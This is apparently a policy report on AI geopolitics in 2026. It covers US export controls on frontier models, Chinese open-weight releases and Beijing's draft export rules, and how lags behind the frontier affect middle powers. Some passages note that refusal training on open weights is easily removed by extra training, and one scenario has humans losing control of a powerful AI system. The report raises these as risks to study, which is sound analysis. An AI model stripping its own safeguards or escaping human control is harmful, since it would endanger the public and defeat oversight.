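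American customers got access back first. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day. In return, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

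OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The same month, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, but the government has kept its new role in deciding who gets a model first.

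Allies objected at once. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and the French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to back companies such as Mistral. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Semafor reports American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider, which may have been part of the original problem.

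On 13 May, Leicht had predicted in *Threading the Needle* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". Companies soon began marketing to customers who feared losing access. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls, while the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers abroad to adopt open-weight models.

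### What a downloaded copy secures

An order like the one of 12 June can't disable model weights stored on a ministry's own disk. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on one ordinary hard drive, so even a state that can't yet afford the chips to run such a model can keep a copy. Khawam argues that export controls work only at chokepoints and cannot restrict weights once they are public.

Some of those chokepoints can stop users from running a model they have already downloaded. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, including many of those in Europe and the Gulf. If the US government barred these companies from running Chinese models, a laboratory that rented chips from Amazon or Microsoft would still have the weights of Kimi K3 but might have nowhere to run them. Downloading a model fully protects a state against losing access only if the state also controls enough chips to run it.

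The copy also becomes outdated. If nobody published a better open model for a year, Kimi K3.1 Pro would go from about three months behind the leaders to about 15. Post-training could slow this down, as Zhipu AI showed when it improved GLM-5.2 without a new base model, but the leaders post-train their models too.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues that if Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, the products Western companies have built on them would keep working but fall behind. Developers and researchers would no longer get stronger open models to build on, to use as teachers for smaller models, or to use as a source of training data.

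Meta's Llama has been the most common base for national models adapted from an open one, but the investor Tunguz notes that Meta turned to closed development in 2025. Meta has since released an open model, Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives as an example of a model small enough for a personal device. The national models built on Llama still work, but their developers have had to choose between keeping an old base and repeating the training on another company's model.

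### Why developers give weights away

Openly releasing a model that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars seems like a strange business decision. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the practice in China to late 2022. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Chinese developers had to catch up with a product that was popular worldwide, and open-weight models soon became central to their efforts.

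Publishing a model can help a latecomer win customers who would never send their data to an unknown company in Beijing but may run its model on their own machines. Outside engineers also find faults in the model and write software for it. Low prices matter too, since most office work doesn't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries, and a Mozilla executive who says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. By Tunguz's figures, Chinese open models' share of global AI use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at the end of 2025.

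Some developers also sell things that go with a model. Alibaba rents out computing power, so a popular free model can bring it cloud customers. Lawfare compares the weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese telecoms companies entered Africa. That equipment was useful only as part of a much larger system. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a strong position in its own network.

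The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage open releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing power. A Chinese developer that is short of chips can't serve the whole world from its own data centres, but foreign users who download the model run it on their own chips. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, adds that cheap models spread through Chinese factories and produce data that improves later models. That benefit comes mostly from use inside China, because a foreign laboratory that runs the model privately sends no data back.

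These reasons are strongest for a developer that is behind, because the better a model is, the more revenue its developer gives up by publishing it. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year by selling access to its model, and publishing the weights would send a quarter of that business to cheaper hosts. Publishing would cost it $50 million a year, which it might easily recover in cloud sales, recruits and reputation. If its next model is good enough to earn $2 billion a year, losing the same quarter would cost $500 million, and the other benefits are unlikely to have grown tenfold.

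A developer that is short of chips loses little by letting others run its model for customers it couldn't have served itself. American chip controls may therefore be helping to keep Chinese models open, and this motive for openness would weaken if China's chip supply improved.

Moonshot already compromises by selling its models before it publishes their weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, and it waited 12 days after launching Kimi K3.1 Pro to publish that model's weights. It could easily lengthen the delay. Alibaba goes further and withholds the weights of its largest models. It launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing them, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, so the Qwen4-Max launch is weak evidence that new rules forced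 the decision. A cloud company has an obvious commercial reason to publish its mid-sized models and sell the best one as a service.

### China's draft export controls

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that observers have expected Beijing to stop open releases ever since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the releases have continued. The prediction looked more serious in July 2026. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, about a month after Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as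 barring public release.

Ten days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the official aim is to stop people from misusing AI, for example to write malicious code that attacks infrastructure.

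China's proposed export controls would ban outright the export of AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code. The ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities would be restricted. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the 23 entries also include core technologies of large language models, so the controls could cover the general models that middle powers want.

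The draft would affect foreign users differently depending on how they get the model. The table is based on the commerce ministry's explanation in Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

| How a foreign user gets a Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Downloads new weights that contain restricted technology | The developer gets an automatic licence to publish |
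| Uses the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Runs a lightweight version on a local device | Outside the controls |
| Uses a copy that the Chinese developer runs on its own cloud abroad | Simplified procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| Gets a private copy of a restricted model for its own data centre | The developer needs an export licence |

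The last row matters most for closed Chinese models. Under the draft, a Gulf ministry might need Beijing's approval to run Qwen4-Max on its own machines, but not to rent access to the same model, which would leave it dependent on a Chinese service. The Chinese ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads, so membership could eventually affect who can get which exports.

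The draft is more lenient on open models than the July talks had suggested. The ministry describes its automatic licences as close to "declare and export at once" and says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri is more worried and sees a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open-weight models.

That worry has some basis even though the draft exempts so much. Publishing weights would require an export licence, and a government that grants such licences automatically in 2027 could start refusing them in 2028 without a new law. Developers would also have to judge whether a general model that can write malicious code falls under the ban or only under the restrictions. A broad reading of the ban could cover almost any leading model, because skill at writing ordinary software carries over to writing attacks.

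The comment period ended on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences to use them abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that this requirement lasts until the final rules take effect.

Developers' releases since then are more encouraging than the draft alone. Between the July talks and early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the registration rule took effect. It is unclear whether Moonshot had to register it, but the rule evidently didn't prevent the release. This is good evidence that Beijing hadn't ended open releases by November, but weaker evidence about 2027, when the models will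 be more capable and the final rules may be in force.

### Taking dangerous skills out before release

A developer worried about misuse, or about how its government will respond to misuse, can try to make a model safer before publishing it, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests. This works poorly for open weights because, as Hedlin and CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* both note, users can easily remove such safeguards. The knowledge needed to answer harmful requests is still in the weights, and a little extra training is often enough to make the model output it again.

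Moonshot tried a deeper method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Anyone who wants the skill back has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over it.

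AISI's tests support the same conclusion, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks. Breaking into a network takes many skills that have legitimate uses, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why an attempt failed. A developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program.

This is a problem for middle powers because the skills that make a model useful as a research agent overlap with the ones that worry governments. Light filtering like Moonshot's probably does little harm to research, but there is no direct measurement, because Prime Intellect tested Kimi K3 and not its filtered successor. If regulators required enough filtering to remove the danger, the published models might become much worse at running experiments. States would also lose some help with defence, because the people who protect a power grid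 need to know how attackers would get in.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach between a ban and free release, in which a developer would open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supported. A national laboratory might benefit if it counted as a trusted recipient of the weights. But the developer or its government would choose the recipients, which is what made closed models unreliable in June.

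### American and European supply

If Chinese releases stopped, the best replacement at the end of 2026 would be Amazon's Ergo. A state that switched would start about three months further behind. Amazon has a clear motive to publish open models, because it rents out the chips that customers need to run them. But it is also a large investor in Anthropic, which gives it a reason not to publish anything that takes too much business from Claude. It would therefore be risky for a state to base its national strategy on Amazon's releases alone.

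American open models have also come out less often than Chinese ones. When the American coding company Cursor needed a base for its own model, it chose Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that was eight weeks old. OpenAI's GPT-OSS was eight months old at the time. Tunguz puts the average age of leading open models at eight months for American ones and seven weeks for Chinese ones.

Whether more American open models follow depends partly on an argument in Washington that Kimi K3 set off. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that Kimi K3's release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. The dispute is partly about distillation, because some Americans believe Moonshot trained Kimi on the outputs of American models, and partly about whether to restrict open weights.

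On 24 July more than 200 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter opposing such restrictions. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI added its name days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Anthropic is not a listed signatory.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that others can modify them in ways that are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also ask policymakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to address unlawful copying with narrower laws. Many of them sell chips, cloud services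 or software that runs on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. What happened to British hospitals in June fits the argument about single points of failure fairly well.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules against open weights would leave other countries to release them. An American ban on publishing weights would bind Amazon but not Moonshot. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open weights would be workable at all.

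The American position is inconsistent. On 24 July, while officials were debating whether to blacklist Chinese open models, the United States and 20 other Pacific economies met in Chengdu and endorsed open-source AI with strong security safeguards, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

The American measures under discussion would have different effects on a middle power. A ban on American open weights would remove the main alternative to Chinese ones. A blacklist of Chinese models could stop American cloud companies from running them. The files would still be available, but they might be harder to download, since Moonshot distributes its weights through Hugging Face, an American company. Effective limits on distillation could slow Chinese developers and make every later open model lag further behind, though they wouldn't affect models already published. A state can prepare for a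 blacklist by keeping its own copies of the models and its own chips to run them, but it can't do anything about slower progress in China.

Europe could be a third source. CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Mistral publishes large models that European governments could run without depending on either superpower's developers. But it has kept several of its strongest models closed, and its best trailed a Korean startup's in August. Its customers include companies and ministries that want control of their systems, so it has a steadier reason to publish than a developer that mainly wants to catch up has. Like the others, though, it would be tempted to keep a model closed if the model were good enough to sell at a high price.

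### Will governments tolerate open models near the frontier?

Security may matter more than the commercial motives. In an interview with Reed (2026) a week after the June cut-off, Leicht questioned whether the US would export chips to allies trying to build their own frontier model. American officials had just declared Fable 5 too dangerous for the open market because someone might jailbreak it. He asked why they would then supply a European project that planned to build an equivalent model and use it however it liked.

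The same reasoning applies with more force to open weights. Washington would know where to find a European laboratory and could put pressure on its government. But anyone, including criminals, can get a published model, and users who train away its refusals don't need a jailbreak. If governments are frightened of the best closed models, they should also be frightened of an open model that reaches the same level a few months later. On this view, open models can stay close to the frontier only while frontier models aren't very dangerous. Leicht himself treats any strategy short of building a frontier model as a bet, for example that the fast followers will still be around.

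The best reply is that neither Washington nor Beijing stopped the release in November of a model that anyone could download. The model did about as well on AISI's simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Washington had blocked foreigners from using in June. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, had said in July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a model as capable as Kimi K3 to be released with open weights, but Beijing then allowed the release of a better one.

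A second reply is that neither government can solve the problem alone. A US ban on open weights would leave Chinese models available, while a Chinese ban would send users to American companies and lose China the influence it gained by publishing. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other to act first. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, since people will use open models from one country or another.

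Neither reply would hold after a bad enough incident. The November release shows that governments tolerated this level of hacking skill or failed to react in time. It isn't evidence of how they would respond to a model that could help someone design a biological weapon. CNAS expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It also notes that governments lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities. They could therefore approve a model they should have stopped, and nobody could recall it after its release.

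The United States and China might also agree to limit open models together, instead of each waiting for the other to act. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but there is no sign of such an agreement yet. A joint limit would bind the suppliers of nearly all the best open models at once, leaving middle powers with models from Mistral and a few smaller developers, plus the copies they had already saved.

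Developers seem more likely to restrict open releases gradually than to end them suddenly. They would publish their best models later, filter them more heavily or sell them only as services, while weaker models stayed freely available. A state that wants a good model for its hospitals could manage under these restrictions for years, but a laboratory trying to keep a steady distance from the frontier would be set back as soon as Moonshot or Zhipu AI withheld a model.

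## What does a lag of a few months cost if progress speeds up?

If developers publish their best models later, or keep some of them closed, the lag grows. The faster the leaders are improving, the more each extra month widens the gap in capability. Even a state that stays exactly three months behind can end up with models far less capable than the leaders' models.

### Turning months into ability

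OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index had since been rising by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. At that rate, a lag of three months puts a model about 3.5 points behind. If progress became four times as fast, the same lag would put it about 14 points behind, a full year of progress at the earlier pace.

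Two Moonshot models show roughly how much the points matter. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the index and Kimi K2.7 scored 150.5. In Prime Intellect's training contest, where both used the same software, Kimi K3 closed about six times as much of the gap to the human record. If seven points can make that much difference, a 14-point gap could separate a useful research agent from a nearly useless one.

The conversion rate of 14 points a year fits real lags fairly well. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, the model was 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. The closed model GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's score 144 days earlier, and a 144-day lag converts to 5.5 points. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 had 16 months before and was 19 points below the best model. That lag is longer than BCG's range of three to ten months for Mistral. If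 progress were four times as fast, a 16-month lag would equal about 75 points, more than the 67 points between Claude Fable 5 and the smallest LLaMA model Meta released in February 2023.

Progress has sped up before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A developer that stayed six months behind would have gone from about 4 points behind to about 7.5.

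### When the follower speeds up too

A follower also gets better agents, three months after the leader does. If those agents speed up its research as much as they sped up the leader's, the lag stays at three months. The gap in ability is then what the leader gained in the last three months, which keeps growing as long as the leader's speed keeps rising and levels off if that speed does.

| Leader's progress | Points a year | Gap at a constant three-month lag, in points |
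|---|---:|---|
| Slows to the pace of models without reasoning | 6 | 1.5 |
| Continues at the pace since September 2024 | 14 | 3.5 |
| Becomes four times as fast, then stays at that speed | 56 | Rises to 14 within three months and stays there |
| Doubles at the start of each year for three years | 28, then 56, then 112 | 7, then 14, then 28 |

If progress were four times as fast, the follower would have to cut its lag to about three weeks to keep the gap at 3.5 points. Agents might write the code and analyse the results that quickly. But the training run for a newly discovered method takes perhaps three months, by Epoch AI's earlier estimate, and a follower with few chips can do little to shorten it. At 56 points a year, the run alone would put the follower 14 points behind.

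A shortage of chips could also make the lag grow. If the follower's research is only half as fast as the leader's was at the same level of ability, a three-month lag will grow to nine months after a year and 15 months after two. Downloading a new open model would cut the follower's lag to that of the model's developer. A state that relies on downloads therefore depends most on whether Moonshot and Zhipu AI can keep up with the leaders as progress accelerates.

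### Will AI research speed itself up?

Progress could accelerate because AI models help build their successors. Whether this feedback gets stronger depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose that developing a new generation of models takes six months and that each generation makes research 50% faster than the last. If each generation also takes 30% more work than the last, the next one will take 5.2 months to develop, and later ones will take even less time. If each takes 80% more work, the next one will take 7.2 months, and progress will slow down even though the models keep improving.

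In the faster case, infinitely many generations would arrive within 45 months if the pattern never changed. Something would have to stop it first, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, the length of training runs or a lack of suitable data. How soon the shortage of chips would take effect depends partly on how easily labour can replace compute, and estimates of that are disputed.

In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP finds evidence that AI companies are automating more and more of their own research. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast from METR predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. There is less evidence that automation has already sped up progress. Anthropic's Mythos models were on a steeper trend in the company's own tests, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August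 2026.

In November, however, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, almost six points higher than it would have been at a rate of 14 points a year from Fable 5. One model is not enough to establish a new trend, but an acceleration would start with results like this.

IFP also warns that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend rather than make it explode. AI companies could run short of data. Models might also improve quickly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, without getting much better at messier work.

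### What could make a small lead decisive

Index points don't measure how much power a lead brings. An OpenAI paper on international security looks for thresholds at which better AI would upset military deterrence, and examines how quickly such advantages would fade. In one example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. At that rate, ten years would bring a century of ordinary progress, and a six-month lag would equal five years of it. This could be dangerous because several countries rely on their nuclear-armed submarines being hard to find. But a navy would still have to manufacture the sensors and install them across the oceans.

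A lead of a few months could become decisive if research kept speeding up and the leader didn't share its discoveries. The leader could use its best model internally for months and sell only an older one, leaving followers nothing new to study or distil. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use themselves and those they offer the public, and concentrate power in a leading company.

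Several things would keep followers close to the leader. Improvements may become harder to find, and the leader may run short of chips. Factories and clinical trials still take time, however fast the research is. Knowledge also leaks through published papers, staff who change jobs and products that customers can examine. A follower knows which problems someone has already solved, so it can avoid some of the leader's failed attempts.

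### Four scenarios for middle powers

Winter-Levy and his co-authors base their advice on two unknowns, the speed of progress and the frontier premium (the best model's advantage over open or cheap ones). They combine these into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, learns to block distillation and keeps its methods secret. Large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, and American export controls help the United States stay ahead of China. Security agencies then press for tight limits on who can use the best models. Allied government agencies may get special access, but the public doesn't.

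The advice for some middle powers in this scenario is to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or some other source of interdependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. Leicht gives similar advice in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), and adds that a country would have to show it can be trusted with frontier technology by securing its data centres, enforcing export controls and guarding model weights.

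Transform or Die seems to describe a world where progress is fast and the premium is small. Every country could get powerful models soon after the leaders, so the advantage would go to those that reorganised their governments and industries fastest. Open models would be most valuable in this scenario, and a costly national model would add little. Forethought recommends building factories, robots, batteries and solar panels, because powerful AI makes such industries more productive. That advice suits a world where every country has AI but few have enough factories to use it.

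Tiered Access suggests slower progress with a large premium on the best models. The slower pace would give states time to negotiate for those models and build their own skills. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to get the terms in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions under which either side can suspend the deal. It also advises them to keep enough technical staff at home to evaluate foreign systems and to leave the deal if the terms get worse.

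The last combination, slow progress with a small premium, fits the name Adopt for Advantage. AI would then be more like an ordinary technology that countries buy from competing suppliers. In the market-driven world that AI Frontiers describes, a middle power mainly needs reliable income to buy chips and models. A state could combine several open models to avoid depending on any one supplier, though Chatham House warns that managing the mix takes considerable expertise.

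The two variables are linked, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge, because progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power would also favour the country with the most chips. They are also linked because, as the calculation at the start of this discussion shows, faster progress widens the gap in ability even if the lag stays constant. But a wider gap need not raise the premium for tasks that weaker models already do well, such as translation.

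The world could also move from one scenario to another. AI Frontiers describes a country that chooses cheap Chinese AI over expensive American access, then finds that restricted American models have become essential to its security. Winter-Levy and his co-authors therefore prefer strategies that work in several scenarios. They think a strong position at a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost all of them, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. They cite Taiwan's investment in chips in the early 1980s as a large bet that paid off, and warn that countries that wait for certainty may act too late.

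### A model of the race to superintelligence

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, published in December 2025, considers a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, assuming no international agreement stops them. It argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. That country's lead can then only grow, until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower everyone else.

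The model predicts that both governments would put enormous resources into the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives three possible outcomes:

- One country wins and can dominate all the others.
- People lose control of a powerful AI system, which leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human power.
- A country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, and a war between major powers follows.

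The third outcome becomes more likely if rivals can see the leader's progress or predict it easily, because they will know when their last chance to act has come. Secrecy makes such an attack less likely, but it also stops followers from copying the leader.

In this model, middle powers can't protect themselves by acting alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding parts of the supply chain, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would develop replacements at home within a few years. Nuclear-armed states could threaten to use their weapons against dangerous AI research, but it would be hard to define what research would trigger an attack, and the threat wouldn't allow for a smaller response.

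A middle power could instead support one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager" in the model. For this to succeed, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's independence even though the ally could no longer force it to. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the strategy would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

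The model makes no detailed forecast for the case where AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. But middle powers could still lose diplomatic leverage in that case if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

### The case for international limits

Under this model, the remedy is an international limit on the most dangerous AI research. Middle powers could start one version without the United States or China, because it would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

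Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on which research was too dangerous and impose penalties together, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow too, and eventually the superpowers might prefer to join. But the import limits would cut members off from American models, the same loss that upset them in June 2026, before they had much influence on Washington or Beijing.

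A coalition would also need a way to check that everyone was obeying the limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose combining legal bans on dangerous research with several kinds of verification. They believe this would work technically if countries adopted it today, but they concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist yet.

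Countries outside an agreement might continue the AI development it limits. MIRI, the research institute where the draft originated, replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter them. Middle powers on their own control only some of these. The Netherlands makes chip-printing machines and South Korea makes memory chips, but the United States and China control most of the computing power, so the coalition would probably need one of those two countries to enforce the limits.

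A more modest proposal is to slow development down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July plan for a deal between the major powers that would stretch the development of superintelligence from one year to many, "maybe a decade or so". This would greatly help followers, because a country three months behind would miss a quarter of a one-year transition but only a fortieth of a ten-year one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says that slow development could give states and societies time to adapt.

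China is less hostile to an AI slowdown than its official statements suggest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of a slowdown but don't reject it. IFP suggests using the existing dialogue between the American and Chinese governments to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also proposes setting thresholds for risky automated research in advance and encouraging any company that crosses one to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. Middle powers could gain from this even without a treaty, because more of the leaders' chips would serve customers.

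### How strong is the model?

A central claim of the model, that the leader's advantage can only grow, holds only under some conditions. If research keeps accelerating, a constant lag produces a growing gap in ability. If improvements become harder to find, the gap may stop growing or shrink. Followers can also shorten the lag by copying, unless secrecy prevents them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power* is closer to the model's pessimism, arguing that middle powers are unlikely to achieve AI sovereignty if development stays extremely expensive and advanced models can help build new ones.

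There may also be less of a race than the model assumes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the United States and China aren't really racing and that American companies use the idea of a race to attract money and avoid regulation. The paper replies that both governments have begun to show interest.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that superintelligence could bring enormous power but argues that a race to build it would be self-defeating, because the assumptions that motivate the race also imply that it would be extremely dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could therefore lead countries to agree to a moratorium. This is a good reply if governments recognise the danger in time, but a government that expects its rival to race may race anyway.

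Timing weakens the argument that middle powers have no leverage. If replacing Dutch machines and Korean memory takes a few years, and automated research produces a decisive lead in two, the superpowers will depend on those suppliers throughout those two years. They could stockpile chips beforehand or use AI to build replacements faster, but neither would be easy. Brookings also thinks that middle powers can keep some meaningful control over their technology by working together, although none can match the superpowers on its own.

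Forethought shares the concern the model raises about superintelligence but is more optimistic about preparing for it. It advises nuclear-armed states to strengthen their bargaining position by keeping the ability to retaliate after an attack. It also wants middle powers to use their influence early to ensure that a future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. They would then no longer depend on the winner's goodwill, but only if they could verify how the winner had trained its AI and prevent later changes.

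### Signs a government can watch

*The three main doctrines* warns that once the facts are clear, governments may no longer have the time or goodwill to reach an agreement. Governments therefore need to look for early signs, starting with the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures, including Epoch's own index, a combined mathematics score and METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. Using several measures reduces the risk of mistaking one unusual test result for a general change.

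Even so, a change in speed takes time to detect. The margin of error for a leading model on Epoch AI's index is about three points either way. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is hard to tell from chance. After six months the difference would be seven points and much clearer. A fourfold speed-up would put the best model 10.5 points above the old trend in three months, so a government would notice it sooner, but a three-month lag would already mean a gap of four times as many points.

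A ministry can measure its own frontier premium by giving the same real tasks to the best closed and open models every few months. If the open model does almost as well, the premium is small, whatever the models' scores on the index. The tasks should include research and cyber defence, because these are more likely than routine office work to reveal a large premium.

The hardest thing to observe is how far ahead the leaders' internal models are. Useful signs would include how long companies use a model before releasing it and how much of their research is done by agents. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays is an example of the second. IFP wants companies to publish more information about automated research, and it wants countries with national AI institutes to cooperate on verification. Middle powers could ask for this information in any access deal.

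A government should also track how quickly open developers match each large improvement in closed models, and whether Washington restricts more of those models to selected customers. If progress sped up and open models stayed close behind, rapid adoption would become more urgent. If the lag also grew and access became more restricted, the world would be moving towards Chokepoint World, and a government would have to use its supply-chain leverage before the superpowers replaced what it supplies.

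## Does access to open models give bargaining power or create dependence?

A government that uses its supply-chain position to bargain does better if it has an acceptable alternative to a deal. A good open model improves that alternative, even for a state that mostly uses closed models.

### What a fallback is worth

Suppose access to the best closed model is worth 100 to a state, and the best open model is worth 80 after subtracting the cost of running it. The state will pay at most 20 for the closed model, because above that price it would do better with the open one. If serving the state costs the supplier almost nothing, both sides gain from a deal at any price between 0 and 20, and splitting the gain equally means a price of 10. If the open model is worth only 40, the supplier can charge up to 60, and an equal split means a price of 30.

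The most the supplier can demand equals the frontier premium, so a state's bargaining power falls as the premium rises. The supplier can demand concessions instead of money. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states may have to accept limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments or conditions on what they buy, much as the UAE did.

The same open model gives a state more bargaining power in some fields than in others. If the supplier's model is worth 100 to the state, the open model may be worth 95 for translating documents, but it is worth less for AI research. In METR's pilot study, people with a model a few months older worked about 55% as fast as people with the newer one. If value is proportional to speed, an open model that far behind is worth about 55, and splitting the remaining 45 equally gives the supplier about 22.

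In the summer of 2026, the best closed models had a large advantage over open ones for cyber defence. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 broke fully through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, which shows that such an advantage can shrink within months.

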